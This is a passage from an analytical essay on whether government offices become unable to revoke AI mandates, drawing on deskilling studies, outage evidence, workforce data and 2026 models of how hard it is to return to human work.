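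Some workers seem able to keep what they gained from AI. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. They had presumably learned from its suggestions. An office whose staff learn this way could use AI heavily and still have plenty of capacity to work without it.

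Some heavy users struggle when they stop using AI. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long work would take. One said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn. Several also reported understanding their work more clearly and taking more pride in it. The study illustrates dependence but can't show how common it is, because the sample was tiny and Oh and colleagues chose people who already scored as dependent.

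Press accounts of outages fit both kinds of response. During a failure of Claude in September 2025, one developer reported that models from two other companies worked fine, according to *Developers joke about coding like cavemen as AI service suffers major outage* (2025). Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes another who did tasks other than coding until Claude came back. Postponing work makes sense when people expect the service to return within hours, but it wouldn't after a permanent withdrawal. Responses to a short outage therefore reflect how long work can wait as much as they reflect dependence.

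A longer interruption followed the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

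No published study appears to have measured how the suspension affected anyone's output. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and developers were advised to send their work to one of them, Opus 4.8, until Fable 5 returned. When it did, users complained about how little of it their subscriptions would cover. Their complaints show that they wanted the model back, but not that they had depended on it. Like the Italian block, the suspension tested whether users could replace one model with another.

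### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, individuals deciding to use those products, and slowly reorganizing work around them. A laboratory can speed up invention, but reorganizing work can go only as fast as people and organizations change their habits, rules and training. Factory owners took some forty years to get much out of electric power because they first had to redesign their buildings and the flow of work.

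Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that user counts exaggerate the change so far, citing an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours.

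Much of the newer evidence suggests that dependence on AI develops slowly. Most federal uses have not moved past the pilot stage, most firms that adopt AI use it for only a few functions, and the large gains in coding activity shrink by the time a program ships. If public offices will come to depend on an AI mandate only after these limits are overcome, few will depend on one soon.

However, a forecast of how long mandates take to arrive doesn't tell us how quickly they become hard to revoke. An agency might test a system for eight years and then come to depend on it within two. The factory example even suggests that slow adopters end up more dependent, because an owner who has rebuilt the plant around electric motors can't easily go back to steam.

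Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about costly errors also assumes that the errors harm the institution setting the pace of adoption. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, most of the harm fell on the people who received unlawful debt notices, and the government kept sending the notices for years. The scheme used simple calculations rather than modern AI, which if anything strengthens the point, since even unimpressive technology stayed in use. Institutions can slow a risky system down, but they have less reason to do so when its mistakes mainly harm applicants.

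### Use that no one approved

Staff can also begin to rely on AI without waiting for their institution to adopt it. Allen compares the 18% of firms that reported using AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. That comparison overstates the gap, because large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. Weighting firms by employment gives a fairer figure of 32%. Even if every worker at those firms used AI, about 9% of workers would still be using it at firms that reported none. This is only a rough minimum, because the business survey, unlike the survey of individuals, leaves out government employees.

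Informal use weakens the slow-diffusion argument most in offices that trust their records of approved systems. An agency may have no AI mandate and only a pilot in its inventory while its caseworkers paste files into a chatbot and edit the output. Defenders of slow diffusion can answer that such use is shallow, that it took up a small share of working hours in the estimate they cite, and that caseworkers can stop at any time. The South Korean diaries cast some doubt on the last point, at least for heavy users.

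In the invented claims office, reviewers had two and a half years before the backlog from stopping would exceed the million claims they were willing to accept, assuming every caseworker was fully practiced on the first day. If staff had already used AI informally for a year, and this wore down their capacity half as fast as full automation would, reviewers would have only about two years after the grant. At a two-year review, the backlog from stopping would be about 0.98 million claims, compared with 0.76 million without the informal use. The rate is a guess, but there is little doubt that earlier informal use would shorten the time reviewers have.

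### How the pace compares with a term of one to five years

Reviews of public programs typically come every one to five years. Section 702, for example, has had yearly court approvals and a two-year renewal.

AI use can spread far between reviews. In a single year, the share of large organizations scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points and the federal AI inventory grew by 69% to 105%. An office could be running a pilot at one annual review and using the system routinely by the next. A legislature that had granted a five-year AI mandate when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would still be waiting for its first renewal vote.

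Dependence has grown more slowly than use in the measured cases. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italian developers lost at most a few percent of their output when they lost access to it. By 2025 and 2026, an eight-hour outage cut the number of traders publishing a new program by about a third that day, and they did not fully make up the loss over the next three days. These findings cover different populations and measures, so they don't form a trend. Both groups could also wait or switch to another model. A benefits office with a legal duty to decide each claim is less able to do either.

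An annual review would therefore probably come early enough to end most AI mandates. A five-year term carries a much greater risk, since an office could move from pilot to full automation early in the term and spend the rest of it reducing its human staff. For terms between one and five years, the risk depends on how many caseworkers the office actually keeps, which none of the adoption surveys measures.

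A legislature can delay the entrenchment of a spending program by choosing when payments start, but it has much less control over when an agency's staff start to rely on AI.

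## Whether people and institutions lose the ability to do the work themselves

Staff can rely on AI every day and still be able to work without it, like the customer-support agents who kept their pace when their assistant went down. A whole office's ability to do the same shrinks when people practice the work less, when the office stops hiring and training beginners, and when the instructions for doing the work by hand go out of date. Researchers have studied the loss of practice most, though it is probably not the fastest of the three.

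### Experienced people who practice less

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers four Polish centers that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did part of their work without it.

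The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. If the fall reflects lost skill, three months of part-time AI use reduced their unassisted detection rate by about a fifth.

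There are good reasons to doubt that the Polish colonoscopy study shows a loss of skill. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening program for bowel cancer, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors with nearly twice the workload may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also changed between the periods, and adjusting for age and sex may not have removed every difference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

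In the later period of the Polish data, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of it, but so could rushed doctors or healthier patients, either of which would lower detection rates both with and without the AI.

Newer studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their remaining gain over the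 original rate nearly disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. From 2021 to 2023, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI.

These studies do not fully refute the Polish one. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they measured doctors after the AI had gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues measured theirs while they were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical literature up to August 2026 and found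 direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand, even those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The study had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But deciding a benefit claim is nearly all the kind of thinking the pilots had more trouble with, so a lack of practice would probably harm that skill more than it harms steering a plane.

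People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept this in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, their theory of how people give up autonomy to AI, but argue that the delay can still be a failure in fields such as aviation and medicine, where someone needs the skill immediately. A claims office has more time than a pilot. If its experienced caseworkers were only out of practice, the office would have some slow months after a shutdown and then recover, and reviewers could reasonably accept that. Having no experienced caseworkers left would be a much bigger problem.

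### Beginners who never learn

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because several studies are randomized trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster. Both researchers did the work at or with Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against the company's interest.

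Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How the programmer used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
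| Handed over the coding entirely | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone and handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the top three rows avoided most or all of the loss. But each row has only a handful of people, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may simply have been the ones who asked better questions. Programmers who used the fastest approach learned little, and an office that measures its trainees by the number of cases they close would push them toward that approach.

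Other trials also mostly suggest that the way people use AI matters. In a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that a plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version that guided students toward an answer largely removed that harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. How much they had reasoned for themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help.

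Some results go the other way. A trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants found that access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people lost no skill after using it. All of these experiments covered minutes to months of learning, and none followed a trainee through the years it takes to become a competent caseworker. They support the narrower point that an office can't assume its trainees are learning the job just because they are getting through the work.

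### Offices that stop hiring beginners

An office that hires no beginners loses capacity as experienced staff leave, even if AI harms no one's skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. AI produces output that looks like the work of skilled staff, so managers conclude that they need fewer of them and hire less. The harm appears only later, when something unusual happens and few people understand the system. The paper is a synthesis with no new data, but it cites a small-scale example of the mistake managers would likely make. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects but believed that it had sped them up. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much of the work AI is doing.

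Employment data for young workers fit this account. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first estimate, from payroll records a year earlier, was a relative decline of 13%. They did not find that AI has displaced workers on a large scale, so the gap mostly reflects fewer young people getting started in these jobs.

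Remote work could instead explain the decline. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, so they are also easy to do from home, and beginners are harder to train from a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers at one large firm received about a fifth more comments on their code when their whole team sat in the same building. A firm whose staff moved home in 2020 might therefore have started to prefer experienced recruits before generative AI existed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this in their 2025 version by leaving out jobs suited to remote work, and the decline remained. Remote work is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

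Why an office has few junior staff matters for judging how quickly using AI makes it hard to remove. It matters less when planning for a shutdown, because the office has less capacity to fall back on either way. These employers are also mostly private. A public agency may keep junior staff longer because of union agreements or fixed staffing levels, or lose them faster in a budget freeze.

The damage from a hiring stop appears slowly and lasts a long time. Suppose an office loses 8% of its caseworkers each year and a new one needs three years to qualify. If the office hires nobody for five years and then resumes hiring, no new caseworker will qualify until year eight, when about half of the original staff will be left. The invented claims office was assumed to lose half its capacity in 18 months. Capacity could fall that fast only if the agency laid people off or moved them to other work,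 as agencies that buy AI to save money may well do.

### Records that nobody updates

Written procedures seem to offer only some protection, because they can leave out knowledge the work depends on. The US government ran into this problem when it tried to remake a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. Workers in Tennessee had made it until about 1989. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more around 2000 to refurbish old warheads, it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The nuclear agency spent $69 million on solving the production problems, and the refurbishment fell behind schedule. Its scientists eventually worked out that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The workers who made the first batches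 hadn't known about it, so even complete records would have left it out.

Rohde uses the term tacit knowledge for what people learn by taking part in work and rarely write down. Benefits office staff have it too, such as knowing which employers' payslips are unreliable or what usually explains a gap in someone's address history. This knowledge probably matters less there than it did for Fogbank, because the law governing a claim is public and claimants can appeal a wrong decision.

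The more ordinary danger is that the manual falls behind the law. If a legislature amends the rules for a benefit each year, the agency has to update its AI system each time to keep paying people correctly. Nobody has to update the guidance, forms and screens that human caseworkers would use, and after a few years those describe rules that no longer apply. This is an inference, as there seems to be no study of how quickly manual procedures go out of date after an office automates. Outdated manuals are also the easiest of these losses to prevent, because an AI system that has to give reasons for its decisions would leave a large file of worked examples, which might train caseworkers better than the old manual.

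### How long it takes to train replacements

New air traffic controllers in the United States spend a few months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City, then usually another one to three years handling live traffic at their assigned facility with a certified controller beside them. A sizable share never qualify. Disability claims examiners do work closer to what an AI mandate would take over, and they usually need around two years to become fully proficient.

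The FAA also lost more than 11,000 controllers suddenly in August 1981, when President Reagan fired them for striking illegally. Under the agency's plan, supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military staff took over the radar screens, and about half of scheduled flights kept running at first. Officials expected to restore normal staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten. The strike shows that a reserve of qualified people can keep an essential service going through a shock, but doesn't ensure a quick recovery.

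Recovery is slow partly because only qualified people can train new ones. Suppose each of them can train two newcomers a year, so that an office's qualified staff triples annually. An office that has kept 10% of its human staff would be back to full strength in a little over two years, and one that has kept 1% would need a little over four. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that enough recruits turn up, that all of them pass, and that experienced staff can train them while a backlog builds. This fits the mathematical model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), in which whether people return to working without AI depends on how fast they relearn, not how fast they forget.

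### What ending other programs leaves behind

Cash benefits and surveillance powers rarely do this kind of damage, since the officials who paid a benefit or ran Section 702 surveillance still know how to do that work after the law behind it ends. But a program can weaken the alternatives to it. Before the 1930s, American churches ran a good deal of local poor relief. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman's *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd-Out during the Great Depression* (2007) estimates that church spending on charity fell by 30% in response to the New Deal, the federal relief programs that began in 1933. If Congress had ended federal relief in 1939, the churches would have been less able to take over than in 1933. But church charity had always been too small to replace the new programs, and it fell by only about three cents for each dollar the government spent.

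An office that hired nobody and lost 8% of its caseworkers a year would shrink by 39% over the same six years. So capacity disappears at a similar speed when an AI mandate removes it only through ordinary departures. But the caseworkers had been doing all of the government's job, which church charity was never able to do. An agency can also cut caseworkers much faster than 8% a year, because it often pays for the AI by cutting them.

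Some AI mandates would not erode anyone's skills. If an agency uses AI to check every tax return for a kind of error that no human ever looked for, no one loses the ability to do that work. Ending the program would return the agency to where it started, much like ending a benefit. The danger is greatest where AI takes over work that people were already doing and that the law requires someone to do.

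### Drills, reserve staff and rotation

An agency can keep its people in practice by routing some cases to humans, running drills with the system switched off, or rotating staff between supervising the AI and deciding claims themselves. The colonoscopy studies show that this might work. The Polish and Japanese doctors were in effect on a rotation, since both groups still did about half of their examinations without AI. The Japanese doctors' unassisted work did not get worse. But if the Polish decline was a real loss of skill, doing half of the work by hand was not enough to prevent it.

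An office that keeps some caseworkers in practice may still have too few to take the work back. Suppose an AI decision costs a tenth as much as a human one. An office that sends 10% of its claims to people would then spend 19% of what an all-human office spends, compared with 10% under full automation. In return, it would keep a group of skilled caseworkers who could decide a tenth of the claims after a shutdown and train everyone else. To be able to take back all the work at once, it would have to pay nearly the whole original staff to stand by.

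Organizations pay to keep people in practice when someone makes them. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators because regulators require it, and the FAA added training in recovering from stalls after a series of fatal crashes. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing whether they still could.

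Organizations prepare less consistently when no specific rule requires it. In 2014 Dean Sittig, Daniel Gonzalez and Hardeep Singh published a survey of 50 American health care organizations about failures of their electronic records. In the previous three years, 96% had had at least one unplanned failure, and 70% had had one that lasted more than eight hours. Most had adopted some of the recommended precautions, but very few precautions were in place at all of them. These organizations had recent experience of the problem and patients who could be harmed. A benefits agency whose AI system has run for four years without a long failure would have less reason to prepare.

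The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made the skill seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The Navy could reverse the decision fairly easily because celestial navigation is centuries old, and there were still books, instruments and people who knew how to use them. Military organizations also have adversaries to worry about, which gives them a reason to pay for skills they hope not to need.

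A civilian agency would have to justify keeping a reserve of caseworkers in its own budget. The reserve would cost money every year, and the finance ministry would have approved the AI system to save that money. Cutting the reserve would do no visible harm until someone wanted to switch the system off.

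## Why returning to human work can be harder than adopting AI

An office that has cut its reserve of caseworkers compares its AI system with what its staff could now do alone. The value at which it would give up the system can therefore be far below the value at which it would adopt one. Several mathematical models from 2026 are attempts to estimate how wide that gap could be.

### How Lambiotte's model works

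Lambiotte, a mathematician at Oxford, models a large group of people who all do the same kind of task, either alone or with AI. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, s, which ranges from 0 (no skill) to 1 (expert). Work done with AI has value b, whatever the person's skill. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of an expert's unassisted work.

The skill of people working without AI moves steadily closer to 1, while people using AI lose a fixed share of their remaining skill in each period. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how that colleague works. In Lambiotte's main setting, people have a 70% chance of copying a colleague who earns 0.5 more than they do and a 30% chance of copying one who earns 0.5 less.

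People see what a colleague earns but don't work out what they would earn after switching. A long-time AI user who copies an expert gives up the payoff from AI, b, and gets only what their own eroded skill can earn, which may be close to zero.

Suppose first that everyone is an expert working alone and one person tries AI. The experts earn 1 and the AI user earns b, so AI use spreads only if b is above 1. How fast people learn or forget doesn't matter here, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

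Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that no one has any skill left, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, goes back to working without it. The holdout starts with no skill and improves with practice, which makes colleagues more likely to follow. But the holdout may give up before anyone does, and each colleague who follows also starts with no skill. Working without AI spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, is greater than b.

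### Calculating the threshold of return

That average depends on a ratio, r, which is roughly the time a person sticks with one way of working divided by the time a skill takes to adapt. In Lambiotte's illustration, people reconsider once a week and switch about half the time, so they stick with a choice for two weeks on average. Skills adapt over about five weeks, so r is 2/5, or 0.4.

If earnings only weakly influence whom people copy, holdouts give up at a constant rate. The share still holding out after t weeks is e^(−t/2), and their skill by then is 1 − e^(−t/5). Averaging their skill over the weeks people hold out gives r/(1+r), which is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29.

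The exact threshold is a little higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts earn the least and give up first, so those who remain are more skilled than the approximation assumes. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the holdouts' chance of winning over the group disappeared as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34. If people relearn twice as fast, so that r doubles to 0.8, the approximation gives 0.44 and the exact threshold is 0.49.

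When r is 0.4 and b is between 0.32 and 1, either human or AI-assisted work can last. For example, if AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, a group of experts will not adopt it, but a group that already depends on it will not give it up.

How fast people forget their skills doesn't affect the threshold for returning to human work. Once everyone has lost their skill, a holdout starts from zero whether the loss took months or years, and only relearning helps. Lambiotte's simulations confirm this, since making erosion four times faster did not change the threshold. Faster erosion does make it easier for a group to become dependent on AI. When b is 0.6 and skills erode as fast as people relearn them, a group tips toward universal AI use once about 59% of its members use AI. If skills erode twice as fast, 48% is enough.

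Whether a group returns to human work also depends on who has the skill. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of people use AI and 60% are experts. In the first, the experts are everyone who works alone and 43% of the AI users. In the second, they are 30% of those who work alone and 73% of the AI users. Lambiotte estimates that the first group returns to human work, while everyone in the second ends up using AI. Experienced caseworkers who still decide claims themselves would therefore do more to keep a return possible than equally experienced colleagues who have stopped practicing.

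### Assumptions that widen or narrow the gap

Lambiotte's model allows AI users to lose all their skill, which is probably too pessimistic for people with decades of experience. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently built a closely related model with a floor below which skill can't fall. Adding a floor at half of an expert's skill to Lambiotte's approximation would raise the threshold of return at r = 0.4 from 0.29 to 0.64. The gap would then be widest in offices staffed by people who never learned the job without AI.

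The gap also shrinks if skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled people do. Lambiotte's main model leaves this out, but a variant includes it along with the two effects described next. In that variant, the range in which either way of working can last shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI users also earned 40% of their own skill.

In one example from Frigerio and colleagues, where an expert's work is worth 1, AI use jumps when its basic benefit passes 0.925 and falls back only when the benefit drops to 0.325. Their model includes crowding, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work. Strong enough crowding eliminates the gap between these thresholds. That might make it easier to return to human work in advertising or fiction, where originality is valued. But in a public office, a correct decision on a benefit claim is worth no less because thousands of others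 resemble it, so crowding wouldn't make an AI mandate easier to reverse.

### When AI is attractive for only a few months

Lambiotte also tested whether a temporary advantage could leave a group permanently dependent. In this version, when people reconsider how they work, they choose at random 2% of the time. This narrows the range of b in which either way of working can last to 0.48–0.82. The simulations start with b at 0.6 and most people working alone, raise b to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then return it to 0.6.

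If people reconsider once a week, a 15-week advantage for AI had no lasting effect in any of the 20 runs. After a 16-week advantage, the group stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and after 17 weeks, in all of them. By then, anyone who switched back alone would have earned less than 0.6, even though AI was worth no more than at the start. A supplier's introductory discount could have this effect without anyone planning it.

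The four months are illustrative, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. If skills took a year to adapt instead of five weeks, and everything else slowed in proportion, a temporary advantage would have to last just over three years to have the same effect. An annual review would come too late if four months were enough, but in time if it took three years. Frigerio and colleagues cite research suggesting that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks to months, but a disability claims examiner needs about two years to become fully proficient. The thresholds depend only on the ratio r, so they don't determine how many years an AI mandate would take to become irrevocable.

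### The "enrichment paradox" and its critical threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a bleaker conclusion. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations. Their model tracks human capability and the share of work that people delegate to AI. In the model, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. They learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill left.

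Park and colleagues simulated 100 people using AI of different capabilities, where 1 means full human competence. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when AI capability reached 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply.

That figure depends on random variation in the simulation, which pushes some people into dependence early. In the underlying equations, experts can no longer resist dependence when AI capability reaches 1, the same point as in Lambiotte's model.

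The two models differ most on returning to human work. In Park and colleagues' equations, a group that has fully delegated its work stays dependent at any level of AI capability, even zero, because its members have no skill to compare the AI with and feel pressure from everyone else who delegates. This is hard to believe of a claims office whose system had stopped deciding claims correctly.

Park and colleagues also appear to overstate how slowly people recover. In their supplement, they estimate that people who had lost all capability would take about 2,000 units of time to regain half of full capability, even with all AI removed. Solving their learning equation with the same values gives about 92. Their estimate doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns, as it does in their model. If a unit were one week, this recovery would take under two years instead of nearly 40.

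The evidence for the threshold is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observed decline, one of which was the disputed fall in Polish doctors' detection rates. They also compared AI test scores with those of human experts and found that GPT-4 had already reached an average of 0.86 in March 2023. Taken literally, that would have put many professions at the edge of collapse more than three years ago. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do at work, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis that still needs long-term studies.

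### When an organization has no reason to return

An organization may also keep using AI because it is better off that way. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, assume that an organization gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever is cheaper, counting the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage as part of the cost. They prove that if AI becomes cheaper for a task and its cost never rises afterward, the organization will not return the task to the person AI replaced.

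Banerjee and Singh's proof assumes that human costs and the organization's constraints stay fixed and that switching costs are negligible. Under those conditions the result is almost true by definition. It also doesn't show that adoption is irrevocable in practice, since the organization could return to human work at negligible cost but has no reason to. They add that better-trained workers, greater AI risk, new regulation or significant switching costs could each reverse the result.

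Suppose a human decision costs $10, while an AI decision costs $2 plus a $3 charge for risk. A scandal then raises the risk charge to $9, bringing the AI's total to $11. If human decisions still cost $10, the office goes back to people. But if its experienced staff have left and a human decision now costs $15, the office keeps the AI. When AI use raises the cost of human decisions, the gap in Lambiotte's model reappears as a difference in money.

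### If a government orders the return

Nobody in Lambiotte's model plans ahead or can order everyone to change at once. He says a future version should include forward-looking decisions. A government, however, can order a whole office back to human work and cover the losses during the transition, even if no caseworker would choose to switch first.

Lambiotte's learning rule can be used to estimate how such an order would affect output. Suppose staff have lost all their skill and relearn it, reaching 63% of an expert's level after one year and 86% after two. Their output starts below what they produced with AI, then overtakes it, and eventually makes up for the early losses.

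| Value of AI-assisted work (expert = 1) | Time until staff match it | Time until the return pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 1.1 years |
| 0.6 | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 28 months | 10 years |

Reviewers who look five years ahead would order a return whenever AI-assisted work was worth less than about 0.8. People who copy one another with r at 0.4 would not go back until its value fell below 0.32. Much of the gap in Lambiotte's model therefore comes from the lack of foresight and coordination, and a government could close that part. The rest comes from the difficulty of relearning, which matters most to reviewers with short horizons. A minister who expects to leave office in two years would not order the return even if AI-assisted work were worth only 0.6.

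This calculation assumes that output can fall to nothing on the first day, which a benefits office with a legal duty to decide claims could not accept. It also assumes that the value of AI stays the same. If reviewers expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years, the gains from retraining staff may never exceed the losses, and only a harm that the measure of value leaves out would justify returning to human work.

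Organizations that plan ahead have a reason to keep some human skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much to involve its workers in a task that AI usually does better. Involving them lowers output now but prepares them for the times when the AI fails. The firm accepts some of this lost output, and it involves the least skilled workers most because they have the most to learn. But this preparation is worth less as the AI becomes more reliable, so the firm has less reason to maintain its workers' skills while the system works well.

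In other models, people who plan ahead still let skills decline. Singh and colleagues describe work by Caosun and Aral showing that adopting AI can lead to long-run skill loss even when the decision-maker foresees it. In *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), a planner who anticipates AI's progress spends less time teaching a skill that AI replaces if AI lowers the skill's value at work by more than it improves teaching. That may be the best use of the time, but it would make returning to human work more expensive for a later government.

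### How much applies to pensions and surveillance

Giving up an arrangement can be harder than adopting it wherever relying on it weakens the alternative, even if no one loses a skill. For a state pension, that alternative is private saving, which plays the part that skill plays in Lambiotte's model. If the state then withdraws the pension, the effect on workers depends on how fast they can save again. A 30-year-old may have time to do so, but a 62-year-old does not.

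If a legislature ends a pension and is willing to spend the money, it can quickly compensate people for the savings they never made. A claims office can't rebuild its human capacity as quickly, because new recruits need time to learn. It can also lose most of that capacity within a few years, whereas people come to rely on a pension over decades. Reliance could therefore make an AI mandate hard to end after fewer years than a pension, even though the office might recover in a few years and the pension might take a generation to unwind.

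Section 702 surveillance fits the model less well, because the agencies have stayed in practice with individual court orders. The slowness of those orders limits the agencies' ability to fall back on them, and retraining would do little to speed them up. Much of politicians' reluctance to end the program comes from fear of being blamed after an attack, and that fear may be as strong in the first year as in the tenth. Imitation also has no obvious counterpart here, because Congress decides for the whole country.

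A surveillance power that a legislature grants in an emergency might outlast the emergency, much as AI use outlasted the temporary advantage in Lambiotte's simulations. But his mechanism works only if people lose the ability to do without AI in the meantime. If agencies can still use the older methods, something else must sustain the power, such as the officials and contractors that policy feedback creates. The cost comparison in Banerjee and Singh applies more directly. If collecting and searching messages keeps getting cheaper, agencies may keep preferring surveillance to other methods even if they could easily stop.

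## Reliance on an AI system by organizations that did not choose it

An agency that considers returning a function from an AI system to its own staff will look at its own backlog and budget. Other organizations also use the agency's decisions but had no say in how it makes them. They lose out if those decisions slow down, and the agency's shutdown plan may not mention that loss.

### From a benefit claim to a pharmacy, a court and a bank

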